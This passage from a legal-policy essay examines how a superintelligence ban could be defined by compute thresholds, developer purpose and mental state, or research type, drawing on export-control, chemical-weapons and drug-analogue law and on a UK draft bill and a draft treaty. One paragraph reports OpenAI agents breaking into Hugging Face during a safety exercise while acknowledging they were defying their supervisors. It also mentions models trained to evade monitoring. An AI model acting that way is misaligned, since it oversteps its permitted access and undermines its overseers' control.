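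A fixed threshold therefore becomes both over-inclusive, as more ordinary products exceed it, and under-inclusive, as models below it grow more powerful. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the Sanders–Casar pause would not have covered either model.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set relative to the largest training run so far, which would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This suits a regulator with a limited number of inspectors, but not criminal law, because a company's guilt could depend on how much computation a competitor had secretly used.

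Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Given 172 times as much computation per puzzle, it solved 87.5%. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold attaches any duty to computation at run time. Cost still limits this method, since 172 times the computation makes each answer far more expensive. The vagueness of the UK bill is an advantage here, because clause 4 covers chip capacity whatever the customer does with it, so suppliers would also have to report heavy use of a finished model.

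Distillation weakens the link between compute and danger even further. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open Chinese model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is one four-hundredth of the amount at which the treaty requires approval. Most of the ability was already in the open model, which had taken around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but people who build on such a model do not have to repeat that training.

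### Key lengths and supercomputers

American export law has used numerical limits like these before. In the 1990s the government limited the length of the secret keys in exported encryption software so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign messages. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992 the government agreed to ease exports of software with keys of up to 40 bits. By January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, could find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours on about 250 workstations.

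That same month the government began to allow 56-bit keys for companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. In July 1998 the digital-rights group EFF showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At the end of that year the government stopped requiring the promise for 56-bit products, and the Wassenaar members agreed on a limit of 56 bits in general and 64 for mass-market software. In January 2000 the United States allowed retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and Wassenaar dropped its 64-bit limit that December. The 56-bit limit is still on the Wassenaar list, but its exemptions are so broad that it hardly affects most software companies.

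US officials measured computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1994 they raised the level at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500. From 1996, military buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia could get computers of up to 2,000 MTOPS without a licence. President Bill Clinton announced increases in this limit to 6,500 in July 1999, 12,500 in February 2000, 28,000 in August 2000 and 85,000 in January 2001. A year later, George W. Bush raised it to 190,000. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new unit.

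Desktop computers had reached the old export limits by 1999, when Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer. The measure itself also failed. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, called the system ineffective, partly because a foreign buyer could link many uncontrolled computers to match a controlled one. An AI developer could similarly split a training run among several small clusters.

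In both cases the government raised the threshold until it restricted little, because exporters complained and foreigners could buy or build the same products elsewhere. An AI ban meant to hold capability constant would have to lower its compute threshold every year, criminalizing work that had been legal the year before. Arms control offers some precedent for strict limits. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens of warships. But governments owned those ships, whereas AI companies would fight each reduction because it would restrict their own products.

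### A first filter or a ban

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that a fixed threshold would probably fail to reduce the risk. Techniques applied after training can add a lot of ability with very little computation, and nobody can predict which dangerous skills will appear at which scale. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes, and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Cohere had a commercial interest in light regulation, but events since then have mostly supported her argument. R1 and s1 are examples of models that gained ability in the way she described. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which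 OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training computation than its weaker predecessor GPT-4.5.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute correlates with capability, is easy to quantify and hard to avoid, is known before development begins, and can be checked by outsiders. No other single measure, they argued, had all of these features. They therefore recommended compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, but warned against using them to decide what precautions a developer must take.

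Hooker's examples show that a model below the threshold may be dangerous. This is a serious objection to using the threshold as the only legal test, but Heim and Koessler never proposed that. If the threshold is only a filter, missing R1 would be a small failure, because regulators could still examine it on other grounds, as the EU can through its power to designate models. Under a ban with no such power, R1 would be legal.

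Catching models that a rule should not cover also does less harm when the threshold is only a filter. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took a few times 10²¹ FLOP to train and falls below every threshold in this section. But ESM3, a 2024 model that helps biologists design proteins, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just above the treaty's threshold for a ban. Its developer would have needed one of the exemptions the treaty allows for work such as medical technology. Under EU rules, a narrow model of that size does not even count as general-purpose.

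The 10²⁵ pause in the Sanders–Casar bill falls between these uses. As a temporary halt with a review date, it would do what its sponsors want, because the largest companies had trained their leading models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, and Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. The longer the pause lasted, the more a company could achieve with training runs just below the threshold. A compute threshold is much better suited to an offence of starting a large run without notifying the regulator, because a jury would only have to decide how many chips were used and for how long, not how dangerous the model might have been.

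## Defining by purpose and state of mind

A purpose-based definition makes the developer's aim part of the offence. Records of chips and hours can show how large a training run was, but not what the developer wanted from it. Governments already define chemical weapons by purpose, because chlorine can purify drinking water or poison soldiers. This approach is harder to apply to AI, since a company can build a dangerous system while sincerely wanting a harmless one.

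### What the thing is and who is guilty

A law can use the defendant's state of mind to define what is prohibited, or only to decide who is guilty. English weapons law does both. Section 139 of the Criminal Justice Act takes the second approach. It defines a bladed article by its shape, so a knife sewn into a coat's lining counts even if the wearer does not know it is there. The prosecutor must also prove that the wearer knew about the knife, and this mental-state requirement protects people who carry one unknowingly.

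The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 defines an "offensive weapon" partly by purpose. Any article counts if the person carrying it intends to injure somebody with it. An electrician's screwdriver, ordinarily a work tool, becomes an offensive weapon if the electrician carries it to stab a neighbour.

A ban on AI development can define the prohibited act by the developer's purpose, or define it another way and require a mental state for liability. "Nobody may train a model in order to exceed human ability at most tasks" is a purpose-based definition, because training a model without that aim is not prohibited. "Nobody may knowingly train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP" is a compute-based definition with a mental state attached. The word "knowingly" protects a chief executive whose staff did the training in secret, but it doesn't change which models are illegal.

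### Five levels of fault

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have copied, ranks mental states from purpose down to negligence. Strict liability falls below negligence and does not depend on the defendant's state of mind.

| Mental state | What a prosecutor would have to prove about an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | It wanted to build the forbidden system |
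| Knowledge | It was practically certain that its work would produce one |
| Recklessness | It was aware of a substantial risk and took it without justification |
| Negligence | It failed to notice a substantial risk that a reasonable developer would have noticed |
| Strict liability | It built the system |

English courts call the most culpable state of mind "intention", and let a jury find it where the defendant saw the result as virtually certain. They also require a reckless defendant to have been aware of the risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, causing about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because the trial judge had told the jury to ask whether the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable adult, not whether the boys had been aware of it.

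Some serious offences carry strict liability. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men for possessing a stun gun they said they thought was a torch. American judges are more reluctant to impose it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not convict a man of possessing an unregistered machine gun without proving he knew the rifle could fire automatically.

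The UK superintelligence bill requires intention or recklessness for its main offence. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill names no mental state. The bill would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions, and American courts normally require intent for an attempt. For a completed violation, a court would probably follow *Staples* and require knowledge of the facts that made the system illegal. A law with a 20-year sentence should state the required mental state rather than leave it to judges.

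### Chemical weapons and permitted purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a toxic chemical very broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. It treats all such chemicals, and the ingredients used at any stage to make them, as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

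The permitted purposes are:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that don't rely on poisoning as a method of warfare, such as toxic rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends a permitted use. Arms-control specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. Chayes, Meselson and Smith applied it to tear gas in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*. Police may fire a canister of tear gas at rioters, but an army may not fire the same canister at enemy trenches.

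The criterion also covers chemicals that nobody had thought of in 1993. The treaty's lists of chemicals, which governments update separately, guide inspections and do not limit the ban. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the lists when attackers used one in Salisbury in 2018, but they already counted as chemical weapons. A definition by technical function could hardly cover unforeseen techniques, since it has to describe the technique.

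The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* made the treaty's prohibitions criminal offences in Britain. The maximum sentence for developing, producing, possessing, transferring or using a chemical weapon is life imprisonment, the same as for developing a superintelligence under the UK bill. The treaty makes the types and quantities of chemicals a separate condition, so a government that holds far too much of a nerve agent cannot defend itself by claiming good intentions. Under the British Act, types and quantities are instead evidence that a jury must consider when deciding what the accused intended.

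Quantity is good evidence of purpose when permitted and forbidden uses need very different amounts. A laboratory testing gas masks needs grams of sarin, whereas an army needs tonnes. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in textile dyes and pen ink. He said he thought it was for textiles. Dutch courts found that he knew it was for poison gas and convicted him of complicity in war crimes, for which an appeal court sentenced him to 17 years. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he also knew of Saddam Hussein's genocidal intent.

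Quantity is weaker evidence of purpose for chlorine, since a waterworks may store more of it than an attacker would need. Equipment is better evidence in that case, because a waterworks has no use for munitions designed to release toxic chemicals, which the treaty bans separately.

Officials also collect this evidence routinely. According to the government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, the British authority compiles annual declarations about chemical activities, arranges international inspections of British sites, and licenses work with the chemicals on the strictest list. An undeclared stock is therefore suspicious even without proof of its purpose.

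### Why the rule works less well for germs

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a similar formula. Article I (reprinted by the National Academies Press) bans any germs and toxins whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The first ban depends on whether the stock has a peaceful justification, so in principle nobody needs to know the owner's intent.

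This has been hard to apply in practice. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, pointed out that the parties have never agreed on how much of an agent each purpose requires, and do not have to declare what they hold. A small sample can quickly become a large stock because germs multiply. The treaty does not restrict research at all, which Goldblat attributed partly to the difficulty of telling peaceful research from military research. He concluded that "hostile intentions, like any other intentions, cannot be verified".

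The Soviet Union was a founding party to the Biological Weapons Convention and declared that it had no biological weapons. It then ran one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked there, and Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

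### Type and quantity in AI

Training compute is the obvious equivalent of quantity, and it is useful evidence against a company that claims a narrow purpose. Grok 4, a general model, took an estimated five hundred times as much compute to train as the protein-design model ESM3. If a company said it was designing proteins but booked enough chips for a run the size of Grok 4's, the booking would cast doubt on its stated purpose.

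The size of a training run is nearly worthless as evidence of purpose against a company that says it is building a better general assistant. Such a company has a legitimate use for the largest run it can afford, and a company trying to build superintelligence would probably start with the same run. Run size therefore doesn't separate the two purposes the way grams and tonnes of a toxic chemical can. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the number of copies is even weaker evidence than the size of a germ culture.

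The equivalent of type would be the data and exercises a company trains on, the tests it uses to measure success, and the tools it gives the finished model. These are more informative than size. A company that rewards its model for evading monitoring software, and counts each success as progress, would struggle to show that the training was meant for customer service. But a company may also use hacking exercises to find flaws in clients' software, or test for deception in order to prevent it, so an inspector would need to see what the company did with the results.

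ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, a superintelligence bill written with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, would provide some of this evidence by requiring chip suppliers to record each customer's purpose, if known. It would also require any supplier, designated or not, to report a suspicion that a customer is using its chips for an offence. A supplier's record would mostly repeat what the customer wrote on a form, but a false entry could later be useful to a prosecutor.

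### One training run under clauses 7 and 8

Suppose a company in Manchester that sells a coding assistant trains an existing model further on 50,000 programming exercises, none of which involves security. The model completed 3 of 40 simulated break-ins before this training and completes 9 of 40 after it.

Clause 7(1)(a) makes it an offence to "intentionally engage in activities designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligence. The company wanted to sell better software tools, so it is probably innocent under this paragraph. If a few hundred of the exercises had taught the model to exploit flaws, because customers wanted to test their own products, the company would probably be guilty. Hacking is a precursor skill, and under clause 7(2) work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as facilitating superintelligence. The prosecutor would have to prove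 that the company intended to improve the skill, but not that anyone there wanted a superintelligence or had even thought about one.

Clause 7(1)(b) covers anyone who acts with "reckless disregard" of the risk of developing a superintelligence or facilitating its development. Under Clause 8, this means that there was a substantial risk, and that the defendant failed to consider it properly or went ahead anyway, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

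The court must presume a substantial risk if the company's activities "have resulted in, or are materially connected with" a material improvement in a precursor skill. A threefold increase in break-ins would probably count, even though the company did not aim for it, because this presumption depends only on the result. The court therefore infers the risk that existed before the run from what happened afterwards. Even if only one such run in a hundred improves hacking, the court must begin the trial of the company responsible for that run by presuming that the risk was substantial.

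The drafters do not say whether a company may rebut this presumption. The next subsection, on breaches of the safety rules, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", while the presumption about risk has no such phrase. A court would probably still allow a rebuttal, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence, but it would have to read that exception into the clause.

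The case would then depend on the company's conduct. Under clause 13 the Home Secretary must prescribe precautions, including filtering training data to remove material that teaches precursor skills. If the company's filter had let through posts from a hacking forum, and those posts were connected with the improvement, the breach would be enough to establish reckless disregard unless the company produced evidence to the contrary. The breach alone carries only a fine, but combined with the higher score it could support a conviction for an offence that carries a life sentence for individuals.

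A company that followed every rule would not automatically be safe in court. The court must also consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the company ignored warnings or test results. Extra precautions count in the company's favour, except those designed to manage a superintelligence once it exists, such as sealed servers and emergency shutdown switches. This exception is consistent with the sponsors' view that nobody could contain such a system.

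Clause 8 also sets a lower standard than its title suggests. A company that never thought about the risk has "failed to give due consideration" to it and can be guilty, even though *R v G* requires awareness for ordinary recklessness. This is negligence in the table's terms. The clause allows for the defendant's own knowledge and resources, which the trial judge in *R v G* had told the jury to ignore, so a three-person start-up would face a less demanding test than Google. But a life sentence for negligence would be unusual, and if Parliament intends one, the clause should say "negligence".

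Continuing after the company has seen the test result may be riskier than the original run, because clause 10 treats each further day as committing the offence again. The company could report itself under clause 23, which requires the Home Secretary to create a scheme so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting accidents. Under the scheme, people who report must show that they had taken prescribed precautions. The scheme is due within six months of the bill becoming law, but the offences take effect after three, so for up to three months a company could be liable with no scheme to report under.

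### The employee who knows one part

In the Second World War, young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, adjusted the dials of machines that enriched uranium for the atomic bomb, but their employers did not tell them what the machines did. Someone who maintains the software that divides training data among chips could be in a similar position, since the work is much the same whatever the model is for.

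Clause 22 makes an individual guilty if they take part in activities that "constitute or contribute to" someone else's offence. The prosecutor need not prove any mental state. Instead, the employee must prove that they had no intention, had no reasonable way of knowing, and took all reasonable steps. Courts have softened similar provisions. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man was caught with cocaine in his bag. Most of the Law Lords thought he should only have to raise evidence that he did not know it was there, and the prosecution would then have to prove that he did.

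The second condition is the difficult one, because the employee must show that they could not reasonably have known their work "would or might" contribute to an offence. The Manchester engineer could probably show this, but almost nobody at a frontier AI company could, since anyone who reads the news knows that the work there might lead to superintelligence. The third condition is strange for someone who meets the second, because it is hard to say what steps a person should take against something they had no reason to suspect. Clause 17 tells the judge to consider the offender's role and seniority, but only at sentencing.

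The Chemical Weapons Act gives employees more protection. Whether a chemical is a weapon depends on the accused's own purpose, so a technician who makes a compound believing it is a pesticide has not made a chemical weapon, even if the director who ordered it has made one. People charged with possessing or transferring a chemical weapon also have a defence if they prove either that they had no reason to suspect what it was or that they told the authorities as soon as reasonably practicable after they began to suspect.

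The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, reached a similar result in a proposed treaty to make individuals criminally liable for such weapons. Its *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* explains that an offender must act "knowingly" and can plead a reasonable belief that the conduct was lawful, though relying on a superior's orders is not enough to show such a belief. The drafters were more concerned with people in authority than with "unwitting subordinates". Clause 22 could copy the two alternative defences in the Chemical Weapons Act, which would also give employees a strong reason to report a suspicious project early.

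### How guilty knowledge can rescue loose wording

American drug law has used a mental-state requirement to support a very loose definition. In the 1980s, chemists avoided drug bans by slightly altering banned molecules. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, which covers substances "substantially similar" in chemical structure to drugs on the strictest federal lists. Most courts also require a similar or stronger effect, whether real or claimed by the seller. Federal law treats such a substance as a banned drug if it is intended for human consumption, which is a purpose element. The main drug law adds a mental-state element, because it applies to people who deal in controlled substances "knowingly".

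In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what a seller must know. Stephen McFadden supplied a video store with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine. He had compared the products to cocaine and crystal meth, but some labels said "not for human consumption", and others said the products contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. The judge told the jury, in effect, that McFadden only had to know he was selling something with effects like those of a controlled drug, and to intend people to consume it. The jury convicted him.

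Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, held that this was not enough. Prosecutors had to prove that McFadden knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They could show that he knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know which one it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict.

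Chief Justice John Roberts, who agreed with the result, doubted the majority's remark that someone who knows a drug's identity is guilty even without knowing it is controlled. He reasoned that most people know heroin is illegal, but that the same is not true of obscure drugs. His concern would apply to a programmer who knew a model's test scores but not that the Home Secretary had listed the skill they measured.

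McFadden also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague without his stricter reading of the knowledge requirement. Thomas replied that a mental-state requirement reduces vagueness, because it narrows the offence and limits prosecutors' discretion. But he added that if "substantially similar" was indeterminate, McFadden's preferred requirement "would do nothing to cure that infirmity". A person can know every fact about a substance and still not know whether a court will find it substantially similar to another.

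The UK bill's test for an improved skill, a "meaningful increase", has the same weakness. A knowledge requirement would protect a company that did not know its model had become better at hacking, but not one that knew the score had risen from 3 to 9 and was unsure whether that was meaningful.

A knowledge requirement also works poorly for a system that does not exist yet. Nobody can know the features of a superintelligence before building one, so a ban on knowingly developing one would catch hardly anyone in time. People can, however, intend to build something that does not exist. English courts can even convict people of attempting the impossible. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who thought he was handling illegal drugs when the powder in his suitcase was harmless vegetable matter. Purpose and recklessness are therefore the two mental states suited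 to a ban meant to apply early.

### A public aim, a medical aim and an accident

A definition based on purpose seems easiest to apply to a company that says it is building superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour note in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an article for ControlAI, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all said they are doing so, while Anthropic prefers phrases like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 that the way to make superintelligence safe is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders calls for global ban on AI superintelligence*.

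A defence lawyer would answer that Zuckerberg was using "superintelligence" to describe a product for ordinary people, while Clause 3 of the bill concerns systems that can neutralise the army, the government or the police. The word is partly marketing, and a company should not be prosecuted for using it to advertise a shopping assistant. The prosecutor would therefore need to show what the company's engineers were trying to achieve. Companies would also stop using the word as soon as a ban took effect, though their earlier statements could still be evidence about a project that continued.

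An offence defined only by purpose also covers people who have no chance of success. Clause 7(1)(a) does not require that the activities could work, so a student who announces a plan to build superintelligence on a laptop appears to be guilty. The Harvard Sussex drafters rejected a minimum scale for chemical and biological offences because it would create a "safe harbor" for anyone who kept production just below the limit. They left trivial cases to prosecutors' judgement. That is reasonable for nerve agents, where a small amount can kill. A hobbyist's small training run poses no comparable danger, so a minimum compute threshold would barely weaken a ban.

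Suppose a second company does the same run as Meta, but to discover drugs. It trains a general model on text, then rewards it for planning experiments and writing analysis software. Under a rule like the one for chemical weapons, the medical purpose would make the run lawful, though the finished model would be as capable as Meta's. Under clause 7(3) of the UK bill, the intended medical benefits would not be a defence, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company meant to improve a listed skill or was reckless.

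Purpose matters much more for a narrow drug-discovery model. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had taken software that normally penalised toxic molecules and made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The software and computer were the same as before, but somebody had to change the scoring rule, so a court could easily tell the two uses apart.

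A definition based on purpose works least well for accidents. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Axios reported that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked, but a criminal court would ignore what the agents seemed to know. Under English law, a company's state of mind is generally that of its senior managers, so the case would depend on whether those managers had ignored warnings that agents could escape.

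The Chemical Weapons Convention sensibly does not count a plant as a weapons factory if it unavoidably makes a chemical on the strictest list as a by-product of permitted work. The chemical must be at most 3% of the plant's total output, and the plant must be declared and open to inspection. An AI law could similarly allow a small, unwanted improvement in a listed skill if the developer measures and reports it. This would suit the Manchester company much better than the presumption in clause 8.

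### Disguise and good intentions

Critics of purpose-based definitions point out that purpose is easy to disguise. A seller can do it with a label, as McFadden did, but the label may not protect him. McFadden's labels used words from the Analogue Act, so a prosecutor could use them as evidence that he knew about the Act. He had also told his customer that the powders were like cocaine.

Large companies find it harder to hide an aim than a person acting alone, because they have to explain a project to the staff who carry it out and the board that funds it. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought years of internal emails and the private diary of the company's president, Greg Brockman, into court. Clause 38(5) of the UK bill, which concerns activities directed from elsewhere, lists the kinds of records that would help prove an aim: funding decisions, powers to start or stop a project, the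 allocation of staff and chips, and technical objectives. Clause 27 lets the Home Secretary order a company to keep such records.

Hiring is also useful evidence. A company that says it makes translation software but recruits specialists in automating AI research is probably working on something else. The Soviet state hid Biopreparat's real purpose for many years, but it had help from the secret police, and an employee still revealed the secret. Prosecutors have a reasonable chance of proving a private company's real aim, especially if whistleblowers are protected.

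The more serious objection to a purpose criterion is that supporters of a superintelligence ban think the system would be dangerous no matter who built it or why. The criterion suits chlorine better, because chlorine harms people mainly when somebody chooses to use it against them. The companies that supporters of a ban worry about mostly have no need to hide their purpose, since they say they want to cure diseases and make money, and they probably mean it.

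The usual reply is to include recklessness, which covers developers who hope to avoid harm but go ahead anyway. Dual-use law has a precedent in New Zealand's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996*, under which anyone who "intentionally or recklessly" uses riot control agents as a method of warfare can go to prison for life. However, that offence concerns the use of an existing substance, so a court can judge the risk from experience. A court judging a training run would still have to rely on forecasts of what the model might be able to do, and a recklessness standard would not make those forecasts more reliable.

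Public statements by AI executives have made awareness of the risk easier to prove. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI, though he was not referring to any particular training run. If awareness were the only test, companies would learn to stop estimating risks and to keep quiet about them. This is the best argument for the low standard in clause 8, because a developer that avoids thinking about the risk would still be caught for failing to consider it.

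A purpose test is most useful as a supplement to a measurable limit, to catch people who evade it. Suppose a law caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP and a company trains three models at 4 × 10²⁴ each in order to combine them. An engineer could claim a scientific reason for the split, but emails about staying under the limit would show the real purpose. The Sanders–Casar summary already describes a similar rule, a ban on attempts to "circumvent" the law, which a jury could apply without deciding what a superintelligence is.

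## Defining by type of research

An activity-based definition forbids named kinds of research, whatever system results. Some drafters want one because a compute limit gets weaker whenever somebody finds a way to train comparable models with less compute. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that training OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Part of the saving comes from better chips, so the figures overstate what better algorithms achieved alone.

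Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but consider it unavoidable. At the usual rate of progress, training would need less computation each year, so inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong as well as impractical. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Under the treaty's assumptions, 16 hidden H100 chips would need two years to reach the limit for new models. After another jump of that size, they could train an equally capable model in a little over three months. A compute limit would hardly restrict an approach that needed far less computation than today's neural networks.

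### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the MIRI draft treaty restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make violations harder to detect. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computation required
- ways to train outside monitored facilities, for example by splitting a run among distant sites, or to evade the compute thresholds
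- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The treaty permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". According to the commentary, the restriction covers better methods for refining and running a model as well as for training one, and other approaches to AI, such as brain-inspired computing, could be added.

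A Research Controls division in the treaty's technical agency would classify restricted research as either "controlled", which governments would monitor, or "prohibited", which they would forbid. The draft doesn't specify which of the four kinds of research fall into each class. Countries would also have to stop anyone from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research, a requirement that is bound to conflict with free-speech law in the United States.

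The words "materially" and "dramatically" are too vague to justify sending anyone to prison. Researchers could make up for much of this vagueness by asking the division beforehand for a written answer on whether a project is restricted. The division could also change the definitions, so an answer might not last.

To detect forbidden research, Article IX would have each country create an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what is restricted and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, track their jobs, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved techniques, so if inspectors found an unfamiliar one, it would be evidence of forbidden research.

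Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people are essential to frontier AI research. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. They reached the first figure by adding up the 2,708 names listed as contributors to six well-known models and allowing for companies that publish no such lists. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and one of them may have the next important idea. The treaty's drafters admit that a few researchers using ordinary hardware might escape notice.

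### Clauses 6 and 14 of the UK bill

Clause 6 of the UK superintelligence bill defines an "ASI precursor accelerant" as a scientific or technological objective that would, if achieved, make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary must list automated AI research as an accelerant and may add other objectives. Many researchers fear that AI able to improve AI would set off a feedback loop too fast for anyone to control. Clause 14 makes it an offence to "intentionally engage in activities falling within the description" of an accelerant.

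The bill defines automated AI research as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development "to a substantial extent". Its examples range from proposing hypotheses and writing training code to generating data and designing AI chips. An AI system acts with material autonomy if it meets two conditions:

- it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research
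- no human being has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage of direction or design"

Any useful assistant influences the methods, so in practice the offence depends on how often a person gives approval. ControlAI does not define "stage". An agent may make hundreds of choices overnight, and a court could treat them as one stage or as several hundred.

The bill also sets no standard for the approval. Under clause 5, on dangerous skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count. Clause 6 has no such wording, so a company seems to comply even if a manager approves plans without reading them. The drafters could fix this by copying the phrase into clause 6.

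The clause's wrong cross-references all come from one numbering error. The Home Secretary's duty to list automated research appears as paragraph (c) of subsection (1), among the conditions for being an accelerant, where it makes no sense. If the duty had its own subsection, every later subsection would move down one place and all the cross-references would be correct, including the one that now makes the material autonomy test refer to itself.

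The same mistake appears in subsection (5), which should require Parliament's approval before the Home Secretary adds a new accelerant but refers only to itself. Under clause 39, regulations need no vote unless the bill provides otherwise. Read literally, the bill would therefore let a minister create an offence carrying a life sentence, and the offence would stand unless Parliament objected. Clause 18 also attaches the life sentence to an offence under "section 14(1)", but clause 14 has no subsections.

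English judges can correct obvious drafting errors in an Act. The House of Lords did so in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), but Lord Nicholls warned there that criminal legislation may call for a stricter reading, and a defendant facing life imprisonment would cite that warning.

### Six kinds of work under both texts

**A better optimiser.** An optimiser is the algorithm that decides how to adjust a model's weights after each batch of data. In 2024 the programmer Keller Jordan published one called Muon, which he had used to set speed records for training small models. A few months later the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon trained language models with about half the computation that the standard optimiser needed. Article VIII restricts this kind of research if a halving is "dramatic". Training efficiency usually triples each year, so a halving equals seven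 or eight months of progress, and a reasonable official could decide either way.

The UK bill probably wouldn't prohibit Jordan's work, because a person did the research and the only accelerant the bill names is automated research. A prosecutor could still argue that he had recklessly facilitated a superintelligence under clause 7, but that seems far-fetched for somebody working on small models. This leaves a large gap, because human researchers found nearly all the savings that worried the treaty's drafters, and the bill lets them continue unless the Home Secretary adds their objectives to the list.

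**Automated hyperparameter search** programs try many combinations of the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, and keep the best. University groups and small companies use these programs constantly. The treaty does not restrict using an existing tool, though it might restrict inventing a much better one.

Clause 6 comes closer to covering it. A program that tries settings at random is probably not an "AI system", since it does not adapt. One that learns from each trial might be, and it does influence the design. The developer's best answer is that a person chose the range of settings and the measure of success beforehand. The same argument applies to more ambitious searches. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used a neural network to design 12,800 other networks, testing them on 800 chips at a time. Nobody approved the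 designs individually, but people had fixed the building blocks that the designs could use.

**Interpretability.** Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model, mostly to make AI safer. Article VIII does not mention safety research. Most interpretability work would fall outside the article because it does not improve AI systems, but there are exceptions. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", small mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Later that year a Stanford team used tests based on induction heads to design H3, an alternative to the transformer. Under the treaty, someone would have to decide whether the Anthropic researchers should have foreseen this use.

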